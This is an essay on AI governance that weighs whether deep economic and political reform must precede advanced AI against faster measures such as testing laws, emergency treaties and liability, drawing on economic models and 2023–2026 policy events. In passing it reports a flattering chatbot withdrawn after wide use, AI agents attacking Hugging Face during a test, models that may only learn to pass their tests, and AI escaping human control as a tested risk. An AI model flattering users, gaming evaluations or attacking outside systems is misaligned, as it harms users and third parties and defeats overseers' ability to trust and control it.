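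In December 2017 two science fiction writers argued that corporations already behaved like machines with bad goals. Elon Musk had warned of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang replied that this sounded like a technology company. He wrote that the people who run corporations can, like most adults, stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, but that capitalism does not reward them for it.

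Charles Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A company has to bring in money or go under, so companies with very different products end up with the same underlying goal. According to Boing Boing (2017), whose writer agreed with him, Stross thought technology billionaires were projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers.

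Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the likeness but not the conclusion that fears of AI were foolish. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that doesn't prove fusion plants are impossible. He also pointed out that politics rewards whatever wins elections, just as markets reward whatever makes money. If so, moving a decision from a company to a government replaces one imperfect goal with another, which may or may not be better.

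Neither Chiang nor Stross asked for a new economic order before AI could go ahead. Chiang wanted regulation and wanted companies to rethink their behaviour, but he did not want "to abandon capitalism completely". Stross credited safety rules with turning cars from death traps into fairly safe machines. He complained that regulators often come from the industry they oversee, and that they act too late. The European Union's rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, about fifteen years after he thought it would have been useful. A government could address both faults by changing how it staffs and runs its regulators.

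*Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) extends the comparison beyond companies. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which programmers had made a joking symbol of the strangeness behind a friendly chatbot. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as older such monsters. All of them reduce what millions of people know to something simple enough to use. A battery maker, for example, needs to know the price of lithium but not how it is mined. The simplification also loses information, and a person who fits none of the categories on an official form may suffer for it.

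Farrell cannot imagine modern life without these systems, so his argument gives little support to anyone who wants to replace them first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* restates the view and calls for social scientists and computer scientists to study how AI and the older systems affect one another. It also says it is a mistake to see large models as agents in the making. That claim looks much weaker now that AI agents can work for days on their own, but the point about institutions doesn't depend on it.

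### Structural risk and the metacrisis

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe stated a more careful version of the idea in "Thinking About Risks From AI" (2019). People usually sort the dangers into accidents and misuse, which directs attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the situation people are in. Ordinary driving warms the climate, for example, even though no driver is misusing a car and no car has broken down. One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether a more careful person in the same job would have acted differently. If a more cautious chief executive would have released the same model in the same week, replacing the chief executive will not help. They wanted AI policy to cover such risks, but did not ask for AI to wait until governments had removed them.

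Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American speaker and writer on global risks, goes much further. He believes dangerous AI, war between great powers and environmental collapse have common roots in economic incentives, rivalry and culture. He and others call this the metacrisis. According to *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, he considers civilisation as a whole misaligned with human values, and his evidence includes wars over resources, the poorer health of early farmers and the ruin of Easter Island.

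Some of this evidence is shaky. A genetic study of Easter Islanders published in 2024 found no sign that their population had collapsed before Europeans arrived. Life expectancy worldwide has also more than doubled since 1800, which is hard to reconcile with a civilisation that works steadily against its members. Schmachtenberger answers that longer lives are not always better, and that the usual measures of progress leave out externalities such as the growing risk of catastrophe. A full account should include those risks, but also the disasters people have ended, such as smallpox.

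### If nobody needs the workers

Two works from 2025 are about what could go wrong even if AI does what its owners want. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, people lose their bargaining power, as the coffee pickers did in Alexander's example. Each loss can cause others. A company with few employees can still spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to anyone else.

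Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar process "The Intelligence Curse". They compare it with the resource curse, in which some governments that depend on oil revenue neglect their people. Research on oil gives the reform-first view some of its best support. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that natural resources slowed growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make governments more authoritarian.

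Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive and harder to replace, while others work on preventing catastrophes and strengthening democracy. They do not propose to wait for better institutions first.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like Kulveit's treat people as onlookers. They include many ways one harm can worsen another but hardly any ways people fight back. They also assume much the same thing happens everywhere, although Europe's labour protections and China's party control could lead to very different results. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the technology becomes overwhelming, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812.

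The history of resistance supports both sides. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines remained in use. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers can ignore a strike indefinitely. If they are right, people should seek protection while they still have bargaining power. This supports starting reforms early much more strongly than it supports holding back all advanced AI until the reforms are complete.

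### The argument step by step

Alignment means making an AI model reliably do what its developers or users intend. At its strongest, the reform-first argument runs like this:

1. Competition between companies and between states rewards those who give up safety for speed.
2. Aligning one developer's model does nothing to the models of other developers.
3. Solving one danger leaves in place the pressures that will produce the next.
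4. People must therefore change those pressures before they deploy advanced AI.

None of these authors defends the whole list. Alexander and Stross both argue that competition wears down other values, and Alexander adds that one careful society cannot protect itself from careless ones. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning every developer's model would not be enough. It is mainly Schmachtenberger who claims that dangers keep coming from one source. Couldry, who blamed capitalism for OpenAI's failure to slow down, is closest to him in wanting to change that source.

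Although one company cannot make its rivals careful, a rule can bind all of them, as the American car standards of the 1960s did. Well-behaved AI systems might also help to contain dangerous ones, much as email providers use software to catch fraudulent messages. That depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and against an engineered virus it may not be. Rules about model safety would do less to solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which concerns income and political power.

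The worry about an endless series of dangers rests partly on arithmetic. If each new technology brings a 2 percent chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of surviving 50 of them is 36 percent. Cutting the risk from each to 0.2 percent raises the chance of survival to 90 percent. The arithmetic doesn't favor one way of achieving this cut over another. People could change the source of the dangers, or they could get better at handling each one, with faster testing, stronger inspectors and treaties that are ready before a crisis.

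A problem can sometimes be solved without removing its underlying cause. Ice Age glaciers stripped iodine from the soils of the Alps, and for centuries many Swiss villagers had swollen necks and some of their children had severe mental disabilities. In 1922 Swiss cantons began adding a little iodine to table salt. The disease largely disappeared, though the soil is still poor in iodine. A defender of the reform-first view can reply that companies, unlike soil, lobby to weaken the rules that restrain them. This is a real difference, but it mainly shows that a rule needs a public body to keep enforcing it.

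The source of the problem is also unclear. Capitalism does not seem to be a sufficient explanation, because the Soviet Union had no private companies and still behaved carelessly. Its secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, despite the 1972 treaty. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. Rivalry with the United States explains some of this, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Soviet officials did not believe him, and no free press or opposition party could question them.

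Alexander and Schmachtenberger avoid this objection by blaming competition in general, including competition between states. Their diagnosis fits the Soviet case better, but it makes the remedy much harder to find, because it covers so many pressures that any one reform would remove only some of them. Public ownership of AI companies, for example, would not end rivalry between countries, and a treaty to limit that rivalry would leave domestic politics unchanged.

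A single reform that solves many problems is also less likely to exist than several that solve one each. If a reform has to correct five separate pressures and has a 60 percent chance with each, its chance of correcting all five is about 8 percent. Five separate reforms with the same odds have the same chance of all working on the first attempt, but people can keep those that work and try again with the rest. A second attempt at each failure raises the chance of correcting all five to 42 percent.

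Schmachtenberger would reject this calculation because it treats the pressures as independent. If they share one root cause, removing it could correct them all at once. The dispute therefore depends on whether such a cause exists, and metacrisis writers have not described it precisely enough for anyone to know what removing it would involve.

### The danger of central control

Schmachtenberger concedes that an authority strong enough to stop every race would be strong enough to abuse its power. He uses the word "attractor" for a condition that a system tends to move towards, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He thinks the present system is moving towards either a chain of disasters or an authoritarian order whose rulers justify their power by preventing them. He hopes for a "third attractor" that would solve coordination problems without concentrating power.

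In his 2014 essay, Alexander considered the argument that a king with no rivals could ignore competition and rule for the general good. But real kings have rivals, and they have to keep generals and officials loyal, usually by paying them before anyone else. Using such a ruler to end competition between companies would replace it with competition for power within the government.

The third attractor is more a description of a good outcome than a plan for reaching it. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* lists steps including online democracy, different electoral systems, more research on how a small group might use AI to seize power, and AI tools that help people reason together and governments make decisions. Reformers who rely on such tools cannot also insist that nobody deploy advanced AI until the reform is finished. Even apart from the objection that reform would take too long,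 the claim that it must come first is the part of their view that these writers defend least.

### What the proposed reforms have done to technology

Supporters of deeper change usually propose some mix of public ownership, citizens' assemblies, new company law, new voting methods and international bodies. Each has been tried, though mostly with technologies other than AI.

The evidence on public ownership is discouraging. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) found that American power plants, hospitals and water utilities owned by governments broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and were less likely to pay a penalty. Public bodies seem to find it hard to punish each other. Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not get worse at American nuclear reactors after regulated utilities sold them to companies with a stronger profit motive, and on some measures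 it improved. This is probably because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down after a fault. An AI company may lose much less when its model harms an outsider, so a stronger profit motive would not necessarily make it more careful.

Citizens' assemblies have occasionally changed the direction of technology. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology invited a panel of ordinary people to question experts about genetic engineering. Parliament then left genetically altered animals out of its first biotechnology research programme. Taiwan held an online consultation about Uber in 2015 and used the points of agreement in new rules the following year. Stross complained that Europe's highest court took until 2017 to decide that Uber was a taxi service. Denmark and Taiwan acted fairly quickly, but neither was trying to restrain a technology that a rival country was racing to build.

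Company law can change what firms invest in. Until 1994, new German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after that requirement ended. Those with worker directors built up more capital, such as machinery, and paid about the same wages. The researchers did not measure safety, and worker directors at an AI company might want to beat its competitors as much as its shareholders do.

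There seems to be no evidence that a new method of counting votes has changed how anyone develops technology. In 2020, Fargo, North Dakota, began letting voters approve as many candidates as they liked, but the state banned the method in 2025. Giving more people the vote has had clearer effects. Grant Miller (2008) found that after American states allowed women to vote, spending on public health rose and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent, largely because of campaigns for better hygiene. Doctors already knew that cleanliness prevented disease, and the new voters made politicians act on it sooner. This is probably the strongest example of a change in the political system that made people safer, but as with the car standards, the necessary knowledge already existed, and for AI it does not yet exist.

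International bodies have the best record of changing technology directly, mainly because the ozone treaty prompted so much research on substitutes for CFCs. But the treaty was a targeted rule, and the companies that had made CFCs went on to sell the substitutes.

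## 2023 to 2026: the argument that reform is too slow to wait for

The most common reply to the reform-first view is that deep changes, such as public ownership or new international bodies, may take decades, while AI may become dangerous within a few years. So, on this view, anyone who wants AI to be safe has to work mostly with the institutions that already exist. Someone can accept this and still want the deeper reforms, as long as nothing urgent has to wait for them.

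### Five years for a law, five months for a doubling

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had not covered. They finished the Act in 2024. The Commission's power to fine the makers of such models began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

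The table compares the Act's progress with the length of the programming tasks that AI models could complete. The newsletter Understanding AI took the task figures from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. A task's length is the time a human programmer would need to complete it, and a model counts as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds about half the time.

| Date | Model | Length of task | Stage of the EU's AI Act |
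|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | Governments are still negotiating |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Parliament has not agreed its position |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | In force, but hardly any duties apply yet |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours | First duties for general-purpose models |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | Power to fine their makers is six months away |

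Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the length of the problems models could solve doubled about every five months. These problems have clear answers, so the figures probably overstate the models' abilities. Other measures also show progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to past results on four measures and checked which curves best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration.

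The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR's staff study its internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's staff estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they attributed most of it to AI's help with the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes them as saying that one year had brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

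This estimate is less certain than the headlines suggested. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors.

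Even the lower figures make the problem worse for legislators. If a law takes three years to pass and progress has sped up 1.9 times, AI advances as much in that time as it did in 5.7 years at the old pace. At 1.4 times, the equivalent is 4.2 years. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. There is time for a treaty if the danger is ten years away, but if it is one year away, hardly any new law would arrive in time, and only companies' own decisions, emergency orders and laws already in force would matter.

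Governments can also move faster than the European Union did. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought them into force that August. They mainly governed what public chatbots may say, and the officials who wrote them did not have to win an election or a contested vote. President Biden's executive order on AI took effect in October 2023 without a vote in Congress, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. When few people have to agree to a rule, it can be made quickly and often undone just as quickly. The American drug law of 1938 passed quickly and lasted, but a draft already existed.

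### Why Anthropic first backed only transparency

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared American politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Amodei wrote that in the years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

Yet Anthropic had spent the previous year supporting fairly mild laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says this was because few policymakers in 2023 and 2024 believed that AI would become so powerful, and because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. He had seen the second problem in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. A company that writes a rigid list of requirements for future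 models, he says, is likely to spend 95 percent of its effort on ones that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks. Laws are also much harder to rewrite than company policies.

He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could seriously threaten computer security. He now wants the United States to treat the most powerful models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Outside experts would test each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape human control, and to speed up AI research in ways that worsen the other risks. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

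Amodei's account is reasonable, though a company that just preferred light rules would have said much the same in 2024. The bigger problem is that his approach can leave the law permanently behind the technology. Legislators wait until a danger is visible, then need years to act, and by then the models have changed. Amodei thinks current efforts are already at least a year behind.

Congress could have avoided part of this problem by creating the agency first and letting it write the tests later. The steamboat law of 1852 partly did this by letting supervising inspectors add rules as they learned. Such a law requires less foresight from legislators but more trust in officials. Amodei wants safeguards against an administration that uses the power to favour its friends.

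### When it pays to wait

Even with perfect institutions, a society would have to decide how quickly to start using a promising but dangerous technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a planner who makes this decision separately for each sector of the economy. A sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one, which improves faster but may turn out to be very harmful. If disaster strikes, some sectors that switched cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming.

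In a slightly simplified version of the model, a sector should switch as soon as

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g₁) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g₂)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g₂ and g₁ are the rates at which the two improve. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The bracket adds up all of society's future losses from a stuck sector, discounted at rate ρ. These losses are the old output that the sector gives up plus the damage (δ times the new output), minus the new output that it still produces.

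Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one, and a disaster would do damage worth three times the new output. Let μ be 3 percent, λ 5 percent, η one half, ρ 4 percent and g₁ 2 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, the bracket is about 22,100 and the right side is 16.6, which is less than the gain of 20, so the sector should switch. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the bracket is 125,000 and the right side is 94, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait until μ has fallen to about 0.6 percent.

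Faster progress can therefore be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Under the model's assumptions, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid improvement increases the harm from being unable to abandon it. Rapid improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

Acemoglu and Lensman's own example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Their formulas give these shares of the economy that should have switched if no disaster has happened:

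| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The sums grow without limit as the rate of improvement approaches the planner's 4 percent discount rate, so much of the result's size comes from setting the rate of improvement at 3.8 percent. The starting probability is also a rough guess, twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

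In the model, private companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes (an externality). Acemoglu and Lensman suggest targeted rules, either taxing the technology more heavily in the more dangerous sectors or keeping it out of those sectors until a set date. But if governments could spread adoption over 40 or 60 years, there would be time even for system reform. The argument that reform is too slow assumes that nobody will slow AI down, though people can choose to.

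### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous as time passes, even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers harm that shows up only in use. In his model, the more widely people use AI in a first period, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second.

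Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each period, that there is a 35 percent chance it also does damage of 30, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. On average, AI loses half a point per period, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt it. The best decision changes with the way people learn:

| How people learn of harm | Can they undo adoption? | Best use of AI in the first period | Expected value |
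|---|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Yes | Everywhere | 5.4 |
| Only by using AI | No | 46% of possible uses | 0.9 |
| In a laboratory that detects 80% of harms | Either way | None | 4.6 |

In the first row, the planner accepts a small expected loss to find out whether AI is harmful, then keeps or drops it. The second row is a gamble because AI stays in use even if it proves harmful. In the third row, a good laboratory can provide most of the same information without exposing the public.

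In a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans develops the case for acting afterwards. He compares early restrictions with liability, under which companies pay for damage after it happens. In his model, liability often does better because companies that expect to pay take possible harm into account and can respond to new evidence, while a ban made without that evidence may stop something useful. He also finds a case for more research into a risky technology. For example, society should drop a technology that has benefits of 10 and does harm of 15. But if one more advance raises the benefits to 20 and the harm stays at 15, the technology is worth keeping.

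That conclusion depends on the harm staying at 15. If the harm doubles along with the technology's value, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the loss grows from 5 to 10. Gans also limits the harm to twice the value of a single advance, which excludes catastrophes that leave no one alive to learn from them or pay for the damage. The two sides therefore disagree less about economics than about the facts: whether laboratories can find the danger, whether people can withdraw the technology, and whether the damage grows with capability.

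The answers depend on the kind of harm. OpenAI discovered how much its flattering model affected people only after millions had used it, and it withdrew the model within days. That case is close to the first row of the table. A model that helps someone make a contagious virus belongs in the third row, because nobody can recall the virus. Learning in the laboratory can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Neither theoretical model includes a rival country that refuses to wait.

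### What early rules can cost

Gans cites an estimate by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. Similarly, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Europe's 2018 privacy law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

But lost patents and apps do not measure lost welfare. Many of the missing apps had few users, and neither figure includes avoided injuries or privacy breaches. The implant estimate is also awkward evidence against early rules because it concerns liability, which Gans often prefers to such rules. He also mentions research in which companies responded to newly discovered harms by inventing safer technology.

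The cost of a rule depends heavily on whom it covers. The privacy law applied to anyone who handled Europeans' data, including app makers with a handful of staff. Amodei would set a computing-power threshold that only the largest AI models reach. He wants lighter rules for AI's uses in fields such as medicine, where a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory system. He fears that AI will produce more good candidates than regulators can handle, and recommends that they decide now what evidence from computer simulations they would accept. If he is right, slow institutions will cause deaths by delaying cures as well as by failing to stop dangerous models.

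### Working on safety now

One way to deal with slow institutions is to do work that does not need their permission, such as looking for better ways to test, understand and control AI models. Researchers can do this today, whoever owns the companies. Carlsmith rejects the advice that people worried about AI should abandon this work and campaign almost entirely for a slowdown. He especially wants to make AI models safe enough to do safety research themselves, because human researchers are too few and too slow.

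The acceleration at Anthropic might help, since the AI that speeds up its other research could also speed up safety research. But METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, such as making a program run faster. By contrast, researchers often disagree about whether a model is trustworthy or has only learned to pass their tests. AI may therefore improve capability sooner than it improves methods for controlling it. Even after a safety method is discovered, a company may not use it if it is expensive and competitors don't use it.

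### Building the brakes

Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes". In practice, this means testing by outsiders, a legal power to stop a developer, and ways to check what other companies and countries are doing. Governments can monitor the specialised chips needed for frontier AI because they come from a small number of suppliers.

A country can start regulating AI on its own. Carlsmith thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should have to convince a neutral third party that the product is safe, with evidence at least as detailed as regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight. He is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international laws of this kind, but less so about domestic ones. He prefers checkpoints to one long pause, with officials weighing the downsides of more delay at each stage.

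Carlsmith gives a rough way to calculate the cost of delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and he puts the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation at about 0.1 percent. Even if a safe superintelligence could end both dangers at once, he argues, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mostly about future generations. By this estimate, a year's delay is easily worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 10 percent to 8, but not if it cuts it from 1 percent to 0.95. He therefore expects a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years, but he doubts the case for waiting until someone proves AI completely safe.

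Brakes can also do damage by concentrating power or letting an authoritarian country take the lead. A clumsy attempt could discredit the idea before anyone has tried a good version. A power to stop sales would not prevent harm from a model that its developer is still testing, so it matters that Amodei's later proposals also cover training.

### Writing the treaty before the crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, starts from the view that binding international rules for AI are nearly impossible at present. Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to agree only after a crisis, such as a financial market collapse or the loss of control over an AI system, and they want the documents for an agreement to be ready by then.

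They found that crises mostly strengthen institutions that already exist. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries had the staff, data and legal powers to act within days. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which now publishes a list of the most important banks. A bank that passes certain thresholds automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led mainly to stronger national cybersecurity agencies.

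For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines" and conditions that trigger emergency powers. They would give public AI safety institutes, which now mostly test models and give advice, a formal role in a crisis and the tools to help shut a model down. They also want officials and scientists in rival countries to have lines of communication open before a crisis. Chatham House cites as a precedent an amendment to the ozone treaty that phases down a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had fully drafted the amendment years before governments adopted it at Kigali in 2016.

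Chernobyl shows the promise and the limits of this approach. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, governments agreed through the IAEA on a convention that required countries to warn their neighbours of such accidents. A convention on reactor safety took until 1994. The banking reforms were slow too. Britain set January 2027, nearly two decades after the crash, as the starting date for most of the last part of Basel III, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold.

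Planning for a crisis is a useful precaution that takes little effort, but it would be a poor main strategy because the accident has to be bad enough to change minds and mild enough to leave people able to act. Governments also have to see it as a common danger, and they may prefer to blame a rival. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), by two professors, of law and of computer science, calls for an international AI agency now. If crises do favour existing institutions, that is a good reason to create at least a small agency early, even if it has few powers at first.

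### Is AI spreading slowly enough?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this mismatch in speed. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from building and adopting products that use them. Methods may improve every month, but hospitals, courts and factories have to retrain people, redesign work and satisfy regulators. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They think ordinary institutions have time to adapt, and favour making society more resilient over restricting who can build advanced AI.

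Some evidence from 2026 supports them. AI was still a small part of the world economy in March, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. In May, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record for working independently would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. METR's findings hint at something similar. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Exaggeration may explain part of the gap, since the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, but even inside an AI company, something seems to keep overall progress from speeding up as much as individual tasks do.

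Other developments count against them. More than a billion people already use AI, and models can direct teams of agents for days. More seriously, some dangers do not depend on adoption. AI developers use their own models immediately, without the committee approval a hospital might require, and this is where METR found the acceleration. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be attacked by them. Criminals who use AI to break into computers do not wait for a regulator's approval.

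Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most convincing about jobs, schools and medicine, where harm comes through widespread use and institutions can adjust as they go. They are much less convincing about what happens inside a frontier developer. Their preference for resilience still makes sense there, because better computer security protects people against careless AI companies as well as criminals.

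### Depending on the same institutions

Defenders of the reform-first view have a strong reply to most of these proposals. Testing laws, brakes and emergency treaties all depend on the legislatures and agencies that have let the race go on to pass and enforce them. Asking for faster rules does not solve the problem if companies and rival governments have too much influence over those rules.

The public bodies that oversee AI have far less money than the companies that develop it. Chatham House compares the €1 billion that the European Union allocated to implementing and enforcing the AI Act with the estimated $527 billion that the largest cloud computing companies would invest in 2026. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, less than a major AI company spends in a week. The technology industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in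 four years, to $175 million in 2025. France and Germany, which had AI companies to promote, successfully pressed for weaker rules on general-purpose models. Regulators also depend on developers for much of their information, as METR's redacted report illustrates.

Waiting may make reform harder. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on resisting regulation. WPXI puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November 2026 share sale at $81 billion, the largest share sale ever. Millions of people who own such shares through their pensions will have some interest in high profits. If AI replaces many workers, they will lose the bargaining power that helped earlier reformers. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to politics, since reform would be easiest before the industry grows rich, but most voters would not yet see a reason for it.

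But public concern can grow along with the industry. Amodei wrote in June that evidence of danger and public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to action. Either public concern or the power of AI companies could grow faster, so the companies' growing power is a good reason to begin reforms soon, but it doesn't prove that later reforms must fail.

The reply also counts against broader reform, because a legislature too weak or too captured to require safety tests is even less likely to take AI companies into public ownership or rewrite the rules of competition. A reformer could answer that a mass movement might achieve what lobbying for technical rules cannot, because few people would join a campaign for better testing standards. The campaign for a ten-hour day in British mills shows that this is possible, but it took seventeen years from Oastler's letter to the law.

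Quick measures need not compete with deeper reforms if they leave stronger institutions behind. The weak American drug law of 1906 helped build the agency that later enforced a much stronger law, whereas the weak steamboat law of 1838 left no such agency. A transparency law that pays for expert staff with the right to inspect AI companies is more like the drug law, while one that lets companies write their own reports, which no one is assigned to read, is more like the steamboat law.

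## 2024 to 2026: elections, campaign money and AI law

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI transparency laws since 2025, and New York's law also funds a regulator. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Legislators need votes and, in the United States, a great deal of campaign money, so their decisions about AI depend partly on what will win them both.

### Why elections can favour speed

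A safety law costs money now and prevents harm that may come later, perhaps under another government. Members of the US House serve two-year terms. If a disaster has a 3 percent chance of happening in any year, there is a 94 percent chance that it won't happen during a given term even without a law to prevent it, so a member who votes for the law will probably have no benefit to point to by the end of the term. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. This problem shrinks as AI develops faster, because harm that occurs next year will embarrass politicians who are still in office.

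Companies that each stand to gain a lot from a policy also tend to prevail over a public whose members each lose a little. Suppose weak rules earn five AI companies an extra $200 million each and cost every American $10 in added risk. The public would lose more than three times what the companies gain, but few people would write to a senator over $10, while a company could justify hiring many lobbyists to gain $200 million. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying and the chip designer Nvidia spent $1.9 million, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

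Similarly, a data centre brings construction jobs and tax revenue to one district, while any danger from the models trained there is shared with the rest of the world. Labour unions helped defeat bills to restrict data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania.

New technology usually hurts some people, who then resist it. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argued that countries overcome this resistance when they fear foreign threats more than conflict at home. He called this "creative insecurity" and used it to explain why places such as Taiwan and Israel became so inventive. American campaigns appeal to the same fear when they invoke China. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes a Texas advertisement, paid for by the AI industry's main campaign group, that was only about investing in American technology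 to beat China and did not mention AI.

The government's record on chips suggests that this fear is partly a convenient argument. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the following May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government whose main concern was staying ahead of China would probably have been stricter about chips before it worried about safety tests.

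### Worries closer to home

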